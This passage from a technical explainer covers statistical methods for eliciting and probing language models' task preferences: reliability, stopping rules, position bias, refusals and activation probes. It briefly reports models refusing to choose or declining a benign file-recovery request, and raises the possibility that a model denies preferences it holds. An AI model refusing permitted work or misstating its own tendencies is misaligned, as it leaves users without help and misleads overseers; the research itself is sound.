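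The effect is also large with real essays. *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement* (Vitello and Bramley, 2017) compared an adaptive study of English essays with a non-adaptive one. The adaptive study reported a reliability of 0.97, but comparing every essay in a subset with every other gave only 0.82. The share of noise was therefore 18%, six times the 3% implied by the adaptive study. By the Spearman–Brown formula, raising true reliability from 0.82 to 0.97 would take about seven times as much data.

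The non-adaptive study had a lower reliability, 0.70, but its scores correlated slightly better than the adaptive scores with the principal examiner's marks for the same essay and for a different one. The adaptive scores' higher reliability therefore did not make them a better measure of writing ability.

*Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024) reports that Swiss tournaments can also greatly increase this bias, and that existing ways of penalising extreme scores do not correct it. This matters for preference studies because Swiss tournaments are otherwise an attractive way to give every item the same number of comparisons. According to the paper, concern about inflated reliability led the assessment company Digital Assess to make its pair selection less adaptive. No More Marking, which runs the largest comparative judgement platform, stopped investigating its own adaptive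 scheme.

Stopping as soon as SSR reaches a target adds the bias from repeated checks to this inflation. *Adaptivity*, RM Compare's description of its own software, says administrators can end a session at any time, for example once reliability reaches the level they want. In its example session, reliability reached 0.86 after 12 rounds. The page acknowledges past concerns about bias and points readers to two papers on them.

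Nobody appears to have measured how much the standard algorithm for language models inflates SSR. The inflation may be smaller than in essay marking, because 20 responses per pair leave less room for lucky wins and because the gap filter allows fairly wide gaps. A researcher can test for inflation without querying the model by running the whole algorithm on simulated coin flips, with the same number of items and responses, and calculating SSR. The true reliability of coin flips is zero, so any positive value is an artefact. The correlation between replicate runs avoids the problem, because an item that is lucky in one run is no more likely than any other to be lucky in the next.

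### How many comparisons per item

Educational researchers have also estimated how many comparisons are needed for a given reliability. In *A meta-analysis on the reliability of comparative judgement*, Verhavert, Bouwer and colleagues analysed 49 assessments and found that a reliability of 0.70 needed up to 14 comparisons per essay or other piece of work, and 0.90 needed up to 37. If 14 comparisons gave 0.70, the Spearman–Brown formula would predict 54 for 0.90, so the formula is at best a rough guide to differences between assessments. *Comparative judgement as a research tool* (2025) covers 101 datasets and concludes that ten comparisons per item are generally enough. It also recommends a minimum SSR of 0.8 rather than the usual 0.7.

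These numbers do not transfer directly to language models. Gemma's utilities had a reliability of 0.94 with about as many comparisons as human judges need for 0.70. The Gemma run measured a single model, so there was no disagreement between judges as there is with examiners, and its tasks differed far more than essays on the same question do. For a narrower set of items, such as 500 similar writing tasks, 15 comparisons per item could give a much lower reliability. Ten to 15 comparisons per item is a reasonable point to run a first check, but not to stop without checking.

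### When the final analysis stops changing

A researcher who needs the utilities only for a further analysis can watch the result of that analysis instead. If D is the result, such as a probe's correlation with the utilities of new tasks, the researcher can stop when doubling the data changes D by less than a set amount:

|D(2m) − D(m)| < ε

Here m is the number of comparisons per item, and ε might be 0.01. This can save a lot of data, because a probe trained on thousands of tasks averages out much of the noise in their utilities and can perform well even when those utilities are too noisy to rank individual tasks. However, noise still limits the probe's maximum measured accuracy.

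However, the utilities can be stable while the probe's direction is not. When Gilg and colleagues left out each source collection in turn, they also retrained the probe and compared its direction with the original using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Without BailBench, the collection of harmful requests, the utilities correlated with the original ones at 0.990 and the directions had a similarity of 0.959. Without Alpaca, the utilities still correlated at 0.931, but the similarity fell to 0.705, an angle of about 45 degrees. Some of this change may come from training the probe on fewer and less varied tasks. Even so, a study that steers a model with the probe's direction should check the direction as well as the accuracy.

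Using the final result to decide when to stop can also favour a hypothesis by accident. If a researcher trains a probe after every batch and stops when it performs well, some of that performance is luck. Gilg and colleagues guarded against leakage by training their probes on one measurement run and testing them on an independent run with separate tasks. This also protects against a lucky stopping point if the researcher does not use the test run to decide when to stop.

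### A stopping procedure

Nobody appears to have tested a complete stopping rule on a language model's preferences. The procedure below is a synthesis of the evidence in this section and not an established method.

1. Decide before the run whether the study needs the order, the distances or the top group, and set a target reliability. The 0.8 recommended for educational research is a sensible minimum for comparing groups of items, but a list of individual favourites needs 0.98 or more.
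2. Set aside 1,000 random pairs for a final test, and do not look at the results until the run is over.
3. Split the budget between two independent runs with different seeds, each choosing its pairs only from its own answers. This costs no more than a single run, although each run has to choose pairs with a cruder fit.
4. When each run has about ten comparisons per item, correlate the two sets of utilities. The Spearman–Brown formula with k = 2 gives the reliability of a fit to both runs together. If the runs correlate at 0.80, for example, the combined fit has a reliability of about 0.89, and reaching 0.95 would take about 48 comparisons per item in total.
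5. Collect the number of comparisons that the formula gives and check again. Plan two or three checks in advance instead of checking after every batch.
6. Fit all the data together. Report the correlation between the two runs within each topic as well as overall, and for a study of favourites, report how far their top groups overlap.
7. Test the combined fit on the 1,000 random pairs. If one scale describes a decisive model's choices, a reliability of 0.95 should give an accuracy of about 93%.

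If the two runs agree closely but the final accuracy is much lower, more comparisons are unlikely to help. The utilities are already repeatable, so the remaining errors must come from choices that are close to coin flips or that do not fit a single scale. If the correlation between the runs levels off well below the target, the researcher should look for a difference between them that more data does not average out, such as the provider updating the model partway through.

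## What more comparisons cannot fix: position bias, indifference, refusals and wording

Utilities can settle on the wrong values. Random error comes from chance, such as which answers the model happened to give and which opponents an item met, and it shrinks as data accumulate. Systematic error pushes the answers in the same direction every time, so it stays the same size however many answers the researcher collects. If b is the systematic error in an item's utility and s²/n is the variance of the random error after n comparisons, the average squared error is

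b² + s²/n

Suppose b is 0.2 and the random standard error after 36 comparisons is also 0.2. The typical error is then 0.28. Four times as many comparisons reduce it only to 0.22, and no number of comparisons brings it below 0.20. A replicate run does not reveal the problem, because it contains the same b. To reduce b, the researcher has to vary its cause or include that cause in the fit.

### A pair answered "A" in both orders

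Suppose a researcher asks a model to choose between writing a poem as option A and debugging code as option B, and the model answers "A". The researcher swaps the two tasks, and the model answers "A" again. The first answer counts as a win for the poem and the second as a win for the debugging, so the model has followed the position or the letter rather than the content. If the researcher had used only the first order, 20 responses would have given the poem a 20–0 record, and another 200 would have made the preference look even more certain.

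Position bias can be added to the Bradley–Terry model. Let d be the poem's utility minus the debugging job's, and let c be the pull of the first position in the same units:

P(poem, when it comes first) = 1 / (1 + e^−(d + c))

P(poem, when it comes second) = 1 / (1 + e^−(d − c))

The usual remedy is to ask in both orders and average the two win rates. This always leaves the better-liked item ahead, but it makes the preference look weaker than it is:

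| True gap d | Average win rate, c = 0 | c = 2 | c = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 61% | 52% |
| 3 | 95% | 86% | 63% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 99% | 94% |

With c = 4, a fit to the averaged answers would turn a true gap of 3 into a gap of about 0.55, and collecting more responses would only make this wrong estimate more precise. Averaging the log-odds of the two orders avoids the error, because (d + c) and (d − c) average to d. Adding c to the fit as an extra parameter also avoids it. Neither method can recover d for a pair where the model answers "A" every time in both orders, since those answers show only that the position bias is larger than the gap.

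### Indifference or habit

Mazeika and colleagues argue that a model that always answers "A" is expressing indifference, because a forced choice has no option for indifference and always giving the same answer can express it as well as answering at random. In their example, GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, and answered "A" in both orders. In both orders, it chose the money when they raised the sum to $10,000 and the car when they lowered it to $1,000. So the model did respond to the content once the options differed enough in value.

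They also compared fits with and without averaging over the two orders. Averaging gave much better held-out accuracy across a wide range of models, and they take this as strong evidence that models have learned to express neutrality through position bias. When neither option won clearly, GPT-4o usually leaned towards "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly towards "B".

A simpler explanation fits these results equally well. The model could have a habit of answering "A" that adds the same amount, c, to the utility of the first option, whatever that option is. If $3,000 and the car have nearly equal utilities, c decides the answer, but at $1,000 or $10,000 the difference in utility is larger than c. Averaging would improve the fit here too, because it removes an effect unrelated to the items. The experiments therefore show that position bias can coexist with real regularities in the choices, but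 not that the model uses it to express indifference.

Changing the sum in smaller steps could separate the two explanations, though nobody appears to have run this test. A model that is exactly indifferent between $3,000 and a car should take $3,100 over the car, whereas a model with a habit of answering "A" would keep doing so until the extra money outweighed c. If a model answered "A" in both orders for every sum from $2,000 to $6,000, those answers could not all express indifference, because a model that prefers $6,000 to $2,000 cannot value both exactly as much as the car.

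If the model answers "A" in both orders because it is indifferent, recording the pair as 50–50 is correct. If it does so from habit, 50–50 hides a weak preference, and the fit places the two items too close together. Position bias also affects which pairs count as close. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* used 300 "borderline" pairs in one experiment, defined as those in which the model chose a given task 20% to 80% of the time over both orders. According to the post, these include pairs in which the model always took whichever task came first.

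### Both orders or a random order

Mazeika and colleagues asked every question in both orders, while Gilg and colleagues showed each pair in one random order. Randomizing the order keeps position from systematically favoring any item, so the bias becomes random error that shrinks as each item is compared with more items. Repeating the same prompt in the same order does not shrink this error, so researchers who collect several responses per pair should draw a new order for each response.

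For a fixed number of responses, the better design depends on the size of the bias. Suppose an item gets m responses, and let τ again be the typical amount by which a pair's true gap departs from a single scale. If each response comes from a new pair in a random order, the variance of the error in the item's utility is roughly

(τ² + c² + s²) / m

where s² is now the sampling variance from one response. If the researcher instead asks about half as many pairs in both orders, c cancels but the item meets fewer opponents, and the variance is

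(2τ² + s²) / m

Asking in both orders is better when c is larger than τ. These formulas are approximations for a modest bias. A third option is to use random orders and estimate c in the fit, which lowers the variance to about (τ² + s²)/m, less than either of the others. Estimating c works only if the position bias is similar for every pair. A researcher can check this by asking about a few hundred pairs in both orders before the main run.

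### Refusals

A model can also decline to choose. In the GPT-OSS-120B replication described in the Gemma post, refusal rates were about 35% for harmful requests, 34% for security and legal topics, and 26% for attempts to manipulate a model. The post suggests that refusals probably distorted the utilities of these tasks. The evidence is indirect. A probe predicted the utilities of safety topics better when those topics were left out of its training data, as would be expected if their utilities had mainly added noise to that data.

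Refusals lose data, but they also force the researcher to decide what a refusal means. Suppose a model gives 100 responses to a pair made up of a harmful and a harmless task. It picks the harmless task 60 times and the harmful one five times, and refuses to choose 35 times. The gap between the two tasks, in a Thurstonian fit with variances of 1, depends heavily on how the researcher treats the refusals:

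| Treatment of refusals | Share for the harmful task | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 7.7% | 2.0 |
| Count them as choices of the harmless task | 5% | 2.3 |
| Split them equally | 22.5% | 1.1 |

A thousand responses in the same proportions would give the same three gaps.

Models also refuse some pairs more often than others. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked five unnamed frontier models which of two entities a user should donate to, repeating each question up to 100 times until the model gave a valid answer. All five models refused more often when a question included entities they had ranked low in a separate test. The rank correlations between preference and refusals ranged from 0.57 to 0.83. When a model had ranked both entities low, it refused more often than their separate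 effects would predict.

If choices between tasks follow the same pattern, active learning makes the problem worse, because the gap filter would often pair harmful requests with each other, and a model is most likely to refuse those pairs. The order of items at the bottom of the scale would then depend on the few answers the model did give.

Slama and colleagues reduced refusals in their main measurements by making the reply begin with a statement of compliance. This produced valid answers in over 90% of trials, but it changes the situation in which the model chooses. Refusals also carry information about what the model avoids, which a study of task preferences can keep by recording refusal as a third outcome and reporting the refusal rate for each topic alongside the utilities.

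### Wording and context

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether superficial changes to the question alter the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, changed capitals and spacing, rephrased the question, and replaced "A" and "B" with labels such as "Red" and "Blue". The utilities from the different versions correlated strongly in every test. They also stayed stable when the questions followed long software-engineering logs.

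They compared these correlations with those for randomly generated utilities, an easy standard to beat. The outcomes range from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and a model can rank such different outcomes in the same order under almost any wording. As with replicate runs, the correlation would probably be lower within a narrow set of similar outcomes.

Gilg and colleagues report a figure of 0.975 when comparing utilities with no instruction to utilities with "You are a helpful assistant". This is also reassuring, but the instruction is only a mild change. They take the helpful assistant to be the model's default character, so the instruction asks for behaviour the model would probably show anyway. Prompts that assign a very different character change the utilities far more.

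Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, reach a much less favourable conclusion about surveys of models' cultural values. They gave five leading models 180 opinion questions and changed only the direction of the answer scale, or whether models answered in numbers or words. The average answer often moved by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data, which is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

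In a second experiment, the models judged 600 pairs of cover letters that differed in cultural tone, such as individualist versus collectivist. Asking for a comparison instead of two separate ratings significantly changed the results on three of the six cultural dimensions. Asking for reasons before the rating also changed the results on three dimensions, with larger shifts. A forced choice with a one-letter answer therefore measures something different from a rating or a judgement made after giving reasons.

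The same paper re-examines one of the best-known results of Mazeika and colleagues, who calculated "exchange rates" between lives in different countries from GPT-4o's choices and found that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o about every pair of the same 11 countries, in both directions. The model favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no middle option, but chose "No preference" for every pair on a five-point scale.

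The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Mazeika and colleagues also note that the model may deny such preferences if asked outright. "No preference" could be the model's considered answer or a trained reply that covers a real tendency. Either way, the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that models signal indifference by always answering "A". If GPT-4o were indifferent between countries and always picked the same position, its answers in the two presentation orders would cancel and leave no hierarchy, so it must have some consistent tilt when it has to choose.

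That tilt may be small. Mazeika and colleagues fit the utility of N lives with the curve a·ln(N) + k, where k depends on the country. If two countries share the same a, an exchange rate of ten to one requires a difference in k of 2.3a. Assuming variances of 1, a model that responds strongly to the number of lives (a = 1) would then save one life in the favoured country over one in the other about 95% of the time. At the same exchange rate, a model that responds weakly (a = 0.2) would do so only about 63% of the time. A large exchange rate can therefore come from a slight preference between countries if the model gives little weight to the number of lives. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings and did not calculate exchange rates, so their experiment does not show how large the tilt is.

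GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 are similarly sensitive when choosing between tasks. In a small informal experiment with 12 tasks, both models put the same tasks above and below doing nothing, whether they answered in free text or in a fixed format that forced a choice. But the size of the ratings differed substantially between the formats, and for some tasks by more than sampling error could explain. Part of the difference arose because the models refused, in free text, to choose between tasks they disliked. The difference matters for studies that use the distances between ratings, but hardly matters for those that only identify which tasks a model avoids.

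Using several wordings turns part of this systematic error into random error. If an item's utility varies from one reasonable wording to another with standard deviation ω, averaging over w wordings leaves a wording error of ω/√w. With ω = 0.2, one wording leaves an error of 0.2 and four leave 0.1. A researcher can split the existing budget between the wordings without collecting more responses. Averaging does not remove an error that all the wordings share, such as an error caused by the lack of a neutral option.

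### Whether a stable utility is a preference

A model's results should at least beat those of the simulated random chooser described earlier. The fit predicted that chooser's held-out choices no better than chance, so the fitting procedure does not find preferences in random choices. Beating this baseline shows only that the model's choices are not random. A program that always picks the option with fewer letters would also have nearly perfect held-out accuracy and no cycles, but we would not say that it cares about short sentences.

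As a control, Slama and colleagues asked the models to rank entities alphabetically, and the models did so almost perfectly. These rankings did not correlate with the models' preference rankings, so those were not simply alphabetical. But the control also shows that a model can produce a consistent ranking on request even when the ranking doesn't reflect a preference. Researchers have therefore started to test whether elicited preferences predict behaviour in other settings.

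The main experiments of Slama and colleagues used 72 entities. Each model compared all 2,556 pairs five times, and separately ranked 36 of the entities in a single answer. The two methods agreed closely, with rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.92. In new conversations, the models then gave advice or worked on tasks, with no instruction to act on their preferences:

| Behaviour | Relation to the model's preferences |
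|---|---|
| Advice on which of two entities to donate to | Correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 in all five models |
| Advice on dividing $100,000 among 36 entities | Correlations of 0.80 to 0.91 in all five models |
| Accuracy on reading questions when correct answers earn an entity a donation | Positive in two models (0.55 and 0.64), negative in one, none in two |
| Success on complex tasks that require several steps | No evidence of an effect |

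The donation results are strong, but the donation question is close to the original preference question. The model may draw on its opinion of which entity does more good to answer both "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" The donation prompt also described the decision as subjective, which may have encouraged the model to use its own view. The reading test is more demanding because a preference would have to change how well the model works. Even in the two models with positive correlations, the differences in accuracy were small. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* also found no reliable effect on the quality of models' work.

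In *Brief explorations in LLM value rankings*, Hua, Engels and colleagues (2026) studied values instead of entities, using 43,960 user requests, each written to bring two values into conflict. In one, a volunteer on a cold case asks how to recover deleted files, which sets "legal justice" against "experience sharing". Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to give technical guidance, and its reply scored two out of six for legal justice and zero for experience sharing. The researchers treated each request as a contest between two values and fitted a Bradley–Terry model with an extra term for requests worded to favour one side.

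Held-out accuracy ranged from 62.4% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 88.1% for xAI's Grok-4. GPT-4o reached 63.9%, compared with 92.0% with forced choices between outcomes. The items and scoring differ too much to compare the two figures directly, but they show that high accuracy in one format does not guarantee high accuracy in another.

Hua and colleagues then had an automated auditor hold longer conversations with four of the more predictable models. It tested 20 pairs of values, four times each, and the rankings predicted better than chance which value a model would show more strongly. The test favoured the rankings because the researchers had picked pairs with large predicted differences. The rankings were much less useful for predicting refusals. Rewriting borderline requests to appeal to a model's favourite values did not make models comply more often overall. The one exception was Grok-4 on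 one set of requests (p = 0.02), a result the researchers say may be noise.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues, in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, separate what a model values from what it believes. In four areas of medical diagnosis, they asked models for the probabilities of different conditions and for a decision, then worked out how bad each kind of error would have to be to best explain the decisions. For example, a model that treats a patient whenever the chance of disease exceeds 10% acts as if a missed case were nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. Many models were somewhat coherent, but they had significant weaknesses in describing their own objectives and in adopting those a user gave them. A model's account of its preferences is therefore a poor check on utilities fitted to its choices.

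Those who defend the word "preference" use it in a technical sense. Mazeika and colleagues describe a utility function as "a coordinate system for whatever values an agent happens to hold". The claim that a model has one can turn out to be false, and it largely does for the smallest models they tested. Defenders can also cite donation advice and longer conversations, where the measured order carries over to new questions. Sensitivity to wording does not by itself show that a model lacks preferences, because people's survey answers also change with the format of the question.

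Khan and colleagues reply that models' answers are "largely constructed responses to specific elicitation paradigms", so a consistent pattern may be a product of how the question was asked. A reader of the Gemma post raised a different doubt, that choosing a task may be no different in kind from producing any other text. This doubt is a reason not to infer from choices alone that the model wants anything, but it doesn't affect the behavioural definition, which makes no claim about mechanism.

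A converged utility predicts what a model will choose, and often what it will recommend, under conditions similar to those of the measurement. The evidence does not yet support treating the utility as a goal that the model works towards, since the effects on performance are small, inconsistent or absent. Gilg and colleagues also argue that the preferences a model displays may belong to the character it is playing. If so, the utilities describe the model in that role, and a researcher has to measure them again when the role changes.

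## Utilities as targets for probes of a model's activations

Gilg and colleagues test whether a probe can predict a task's utility, fitted from the model's choices, using the model's activations as it reads the task. If the probe works on tasks it was not trained on, the activations contain information about what the model will choose. That information could represent how much the model favours the task, or it could only describe features of the task that correlate with the model's preferences.

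### The pipeline

1. Put pairs of tasks to the model, using active learning to select the pairs, and record which task it picks.
2. Fit a utility to each task.
3. Give the model each task alone, as an ordinary user request.
4. Record the activations at one layer, at the token that closes the user's turn.
5. Fit a linear function from these activations to the utilities of the training tasks.
6. Apply the function to other tasks and correlate its predictions with their utilities from an independent measurement run.

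The activations come from the residual stream, a list of numbers that each layer of the model reads and adds to. Gemma has 5,376 of them for every token. The numbers at a given token depend only on the text up to that point, so it makes sense to probe at the end of the turn, when the model has processed the whole task. On Gemma, Gilg and colleagues got nearly the same accuracy from three tokens around the end of the turn, while averaging over the task's own tokens was visibly less accurate. For Qwen they used the last token before the answer.

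The choice of layer matters more. Gemma has 62 layers, and a probe at layer 2 already reaches a correlation of about 0.6 with the utilities. Accuracy then rises to a plateau between layers 26 and 35. Activations that early in the network probably encode little beyond the words of the task, which suggests that vocabulary alone predicts much of a task's utility. A correlation of 0.6 is therefore not evidence that a probe has detected anything like a preference.

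The fit in step 5 is a ridge regression. It chooses weights w and a constant b to minimise

Σ (μi − w·xi − b)² + α‖w‖²

where xi is the list of activations for task i, μi is the task's fitted utility, and α sets a penalty on large weights. Gilg and colleagues train on 4,000 tasks, fewer than the 5,376 weights. Without the penalty, the regression could usually match all 4,000 utilities exactly, noise included, and would then predict new tasks badly. They chose α using another 1,000 tasks. The exact value hardly matters, since the correlation on those tasks was 0.865, 0.870 and 0.862 for values of 1,000, 4,642 and 21,544. They did not try other kinds of probe.

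### Why each task runs alone

The choices come from prompts with two tasks, but activations recorded at the end of those prompts may already contain the choice. Gilg and colleagues copied the end-of-turn activations from one pair prompt into another, and this often changed the model's answer. It did so about 31% of the time even when the second prompt contained two unrelated tasks, so the activations must partly encode which position the model is about to pick. A probe trained on them could predict choices without any information about the value of either task.

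The probe scores each task separately, from activations recorded when the task is presented alone, so the score can't depend on the task's position in a pair or on the other task. The difference between two scores predicts the choice between the two tasks. A reader of *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, the earlier post from the same project, suggested that the probe might only detect which task was likely to feature in the next part of the answer. The post's author replied that the probe cannot compare two tasks, because its input comes from one. This answers the objection as stated, but the activations at the end of the turn may still encode whether the model is about to start the task or refuse it. Since the model also tends to avoid the tasks it refuses, a probe could predict many low utilities from signs of a coming refusal.

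Running tasks alone is also cheap, since each task takes only one pass through the model.

### Why the test needs its own measurement run

Testing a probe on held-out tasks can overstate its accuracy if their utilities come from the same fit as those of the training tasks. A fit estimates all the utilities together, so errors spread from one task to another. Suppose that only a few comparisons link the mathematics tasks to the rest, and by chance the mathematics tasks win most of them. The fit then places every mathematics task too high, including those in the test set. A probe trained on these utilities will also place mathematics too high, and this will raise its measured accuracy because the test utilities contain the same error.

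Gilg and colleagues therefore test the probe on separate tasks from a separate run. The probe cannot have learned the new run's random errors in training, because they come from new comparisons. Systematic errors such as position bias remain in the new run, so a probe that reproduces them still scores well.

### Probes scored on choices

Mazeika and colleagues trained a different kind of probe on Llama models of three sizes. It predicts a mean and a variance from the activations for a single outcome, and these replace the fitted μ and σ² in the Thurstonian formula. The probe's accuracy is the share of the model's choices that it predicts correctly. This was close to chance for the smallest model, which has a billion parameters. It rose with model size, approaching the accuracy of the ordinary utilities, which give each outcome its own free parameters.

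Mazeika and colleagues conclude that larger models encode utility in their activations. Two features of the experiment weaken the evidence for this. Smaller models choose less consistently, so a probe may fail on them because their choices have little regularity to predict. And with only 500 outcomes and thousands of activations for each, a linear probe has enough weights to match every outcome's utility separately. They do not say whether outcomes in the test pairs also appear in training pairs. If they do, high accuracy would not show that the probe works on new outcomes. Gilg and colleagues avoid this problem by testing on new tasks.

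### Accuracy on new tasks and new topics

On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with measured utilities at 0.867 for Gemma and 0.943 for Qwen. The main text reports a test pool of 1,000 tasks, while an appendix reports 4,000. The standard error of the Gemma correlation is small either way, at about 0.008 with the smaller pool and 0.004 with the larger.

The earlier post found almost the same result for Gemma with a slightly different method. It trained the probe on 10,000 tasks, using activations at the token that opens the model's turn, and got a correlation of 0.86. The probe also predicted 77% of the model's individual choices, compared with about 87% for the fitted utilities it was trained to reproduce.

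A probe could do well on new tasks by recognising their topic. If the model likes mathematics, for example, a probe that gives every mathematics task a high prediction will usually be right. Gilg and colleagues therefore sorted the tasks into 14 topics and trained 14 probes, testing each on the one topic left out of its training. The correlation fell only to 0.834 for Gemma and 0.872 for Qwen.

This is good evidence that the probe does more than memorise which topics the model prefers, but the test is a little easier than it sounds because related topics stay in the training set. For example, a probe trained without harmful requests still trains on security questions and attempts to manipulate the model. The topic labels are also imperfect. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 assigned them, and Google's Gemini agreed with 88% of them on a set of 2,822 tasks, so some tasks from the excluded topic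 probably stayed in the training set under another label.

The correlation also pools all 14 topics. If half the variance in utility lies between topics, a probe that predicted each unseen topic's average exactly but gave all tasks within a topic the same score would still reach a correlation of √0.5, or about 0.71. Researchers who need to rank tasks of the same kind should compute the correlation within each topic.

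### How much the text alone predicts

Some features of a task predict its utility whether or not the model represents value. To measure how well such features predict utility, Gilg and colleagues trained a second linear probe to predict the same utilities from the output of Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a separate model that turns text into a list of numbers summarising its content. The probes trained on the two language models' activations outperformed this baseline, and by a wider margin on unseen topics.

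The paper shows the baseline's scores only in a chart. A summary on OwnYourAI, a commercial website, gives numerical values for them. These values are second-hand and unconfirmed, but they are consistent with the paper's description.

| Model and test | Probe on the model's activations | Text encoder (unconfirmed) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, new tasks | 0.867 | 0.73 |
| Gemma, unseen topics | 0.834 | 0.56 |
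| Qwen, new tasks | 0.943 | 0.89 |
| Qwen, unseen topics | 0.872 | 0.71 |

If these figures are right, Qwen's 0.943 is less impressive because the encoder reaches 0.89 from the text alone. The squared correlation is the share of variation explained, so on new tasks the encoder leaves 21% of the variation in Qwen's utilities unexplained, and Qwen's own activations leave 11%. For Gemma, the shares are 47% and 25%. In both models, using the model's own activations instead of the encoder roughly halves the unexplained variation.

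An earlier post on this work used a weaker baseline, an encoder with 22 million parameters that reached only 0.35 on unseen topics. A reader objected that such a small model was not a fair comparison, so the author tried the much larger Qwen encoder. It came close to the 0.63 reached by a probe on pre-trained Gemma, the version of the model before it learned to act as an assistant.

Even the comparison with the stronger baseline doesn't show why the model's own activations do better. Gemma has more than three times as many parameters as the encoder, so it may simply represent the tasks better. The assistant version's lead over pre-trained Gemma also has more than one possible explanation. It was largest for topics that assistant training concentrates on, such as harmful requests, mathematics and coding, which suggests that the training shaped the values the probe reads. But the author accepted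 that training might only teach the model to gather information about a task at the end of the turn.

A reader proposed a sharper test that uses two models with different preferences. If a model's activations contain its own values, they should predict its utilities better than the other model's activations do. The author noted that models tend to have similar preferences, so the test needs two models whose preferences clearly differ. Gilg and colleagues do not appear to report such a test.

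### How the choice of items affects the probe

The 4,000 training tasks come from five collections, and a different mix would have given a different probe. The refits that left out one collection at a time show how much the probe depends on each collection.

| Collection removed | Tasks left | Correlation with original utilities | Cosine with original probe | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real user requests) | 3,001 | 0.945 | 0.830 | 34° |
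| Alpaca (short instructions) | 3,000 | 0.931 | 0.705 | 45° |
| MATH (competition problems) | 2,996 | 0.935 | 0.748 | 42° |
| BailBench (harmful requests) | 3,600 | 0.990 | 0.959 | 16° |
| STRESS-TEST (conflicts of values) | 3,398 | 0.974 | 0.801 | 37° |

Removing BailBench's harmful requests changed the probe's direction least, even though these are the tasks Gemma avoids most. The change was small partly because BailBench supplied only a tenth of the tasks, but STRESS-TEST supplied just 1.5 times as many, and removing it turned the direction by more than twice the angle. This is evidence against the probe being mainly a detector of harm, and it must depend heavily on differences among ordinary tasks. However, STRESS-TEST also contains ethically questionable requests, so removing BailBench did not remove everything harmful.

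The predictions would change less than the angles suggest. Suppose the activations consist of two uncorrelated numbers, with standard deviations of 10 and 1. One probe adds them and another subtracts the second from the first. Their weights are perpendicular, with a cosine of 0, but their predictions correlate at 0.98 because most of the variation in both comes from the first number. Real activations also vary far more in some directions than in others, so a cosine of 0.705 may be harmless for prediction. It matters more for steering, which adds the direction itself to the activations.

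Researchers should therefore choose items that cover several kinds of ordinary task, not only a contrast between harmful and harmless tasks. Repeating these refits requires no new responses because they reuse the stored comparisons.

### The ceiling set by noisy utilities

No probe can predict the random part of a measured utility, so even a perfect one would not reach a correlation of 1. Write the measured utility as û = u + e, where u is the repeatable part and e is noise unrelated to the probe's prediction p. Since the noise does not vary with p, the covariance of p with û equals its covariance with u. Only the spread differs, since the standard deviation of û is that of u divided by √R, where R is the reliability. It follows that

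corr(p, û) = corr(p, u) · √R

The replicate runs on Gemma gave a reliability of 0.94, so a perfect probe would have a correlation of √0.94, or about 0.97, with the measured utilities. Dividing an observed correlation by this ceiling estimates the correlation with noise-free utilities. For the earlier post's correlation of 0.86, this gives 0.86/0.97, or about 0.89.

| Result | Observed | Corrected, R = 0.94 | Corrected, R = 0.90 |
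|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier post, Gemma | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Gemma, new tasks | 0.867 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Gemma, unseen topics | 0.834 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Qwen, new tasks | 0.943 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Qwen, unseen topics | 0.872 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

Only the first row uses a reliability from the same stage of the project, but its replicate runs covered the training tasks, not the test tasks. The other rows assume a reliability. Under the formula, Qwen's correlation of 0.943 is possible only if √R is at least 0.943, so the reliability of its test utilities must be about 0.89 or more, apart from sampling error.

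Noise therefore explains little of Gemma's shortfall. A corrected correlation of 0.89 still leaves about a fifth of the repeatable variation unexplained. A probe might capture more of it by using other tokens or layers, a nonlinear function, or more training tasks. Noise also cannot explain the lead over the text encoder, since both probes had the same targets and the same ceiling.

The highest correlation a probe can reach is lower within a topic. If reliability is 0.80, as in the earlier example of a topic with little variation, even a perfect probe would reach a correlation of only 0.89. A weak correlation within one topic may therefore reflect poorly measured utilities rather than a poor probe.

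### More tasks or more comparisons

Noise in the training utilities does less harm, because the regression averages over thousands of tasks. This affects how a researcher should spend a fixed budget. Let N be the number of training tasks and m the comparisons per task, so that the budget B is N × m. The error in the probe's predictions that comes from having limited training data is roughly proportional to the scatter around the regression line divided by the number of tasks:

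(s² + v/m) / N = (s²m + v) / B

Here s² is the repeatable variation that the probe cannot explain, and v/m is the measurement noise. For a fixed B, the right-hand side shrinks as m falls, so by this formula, using more tasks with fewer comparisons each is always better.

The Gemma figures give rough values for s² and v. If the total variance is 1, a correlation of 0.86 leaves 0.26 unexplained. Measurement noise accounts for 0.06 of this at 15 comparisons per task, so s² is about 0.20 and v is about 0.9. The table applies these values to a budget of 30,000 pairs, each of which counts as a comparison for two tasks.

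| Training tasks | Comparisons per task | Reliability of utilities | Error from limited data (4,000 tasks = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 30 | 0.97 | 1.8 |
| 4,000 | 15 | 0.94 | 1.0 |
| 6,000 | 10 | 0.91 | 0.7 |
| 12,000 | 5 | 0.84 | 0.5 |

The advice doesn't hold with only two or three comparisons per task, because the noise is worse than v/m predicts and active learning has hardly begun. The additional tasks must also be as varied as the first ones, or they add little information to the regression.

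Nobody appears to have tested this trade-off on a model's preferences. The closest evidence comes from the two stages of the Gemma project, where 10,000 training tasks gave 0.86 and 4,000 gave 0.867. The token and the set of tasks also changed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of tasks. But it suggests that error from limited data is already small at 4,000 tasks, and that the split matters mainly for smaller studies.

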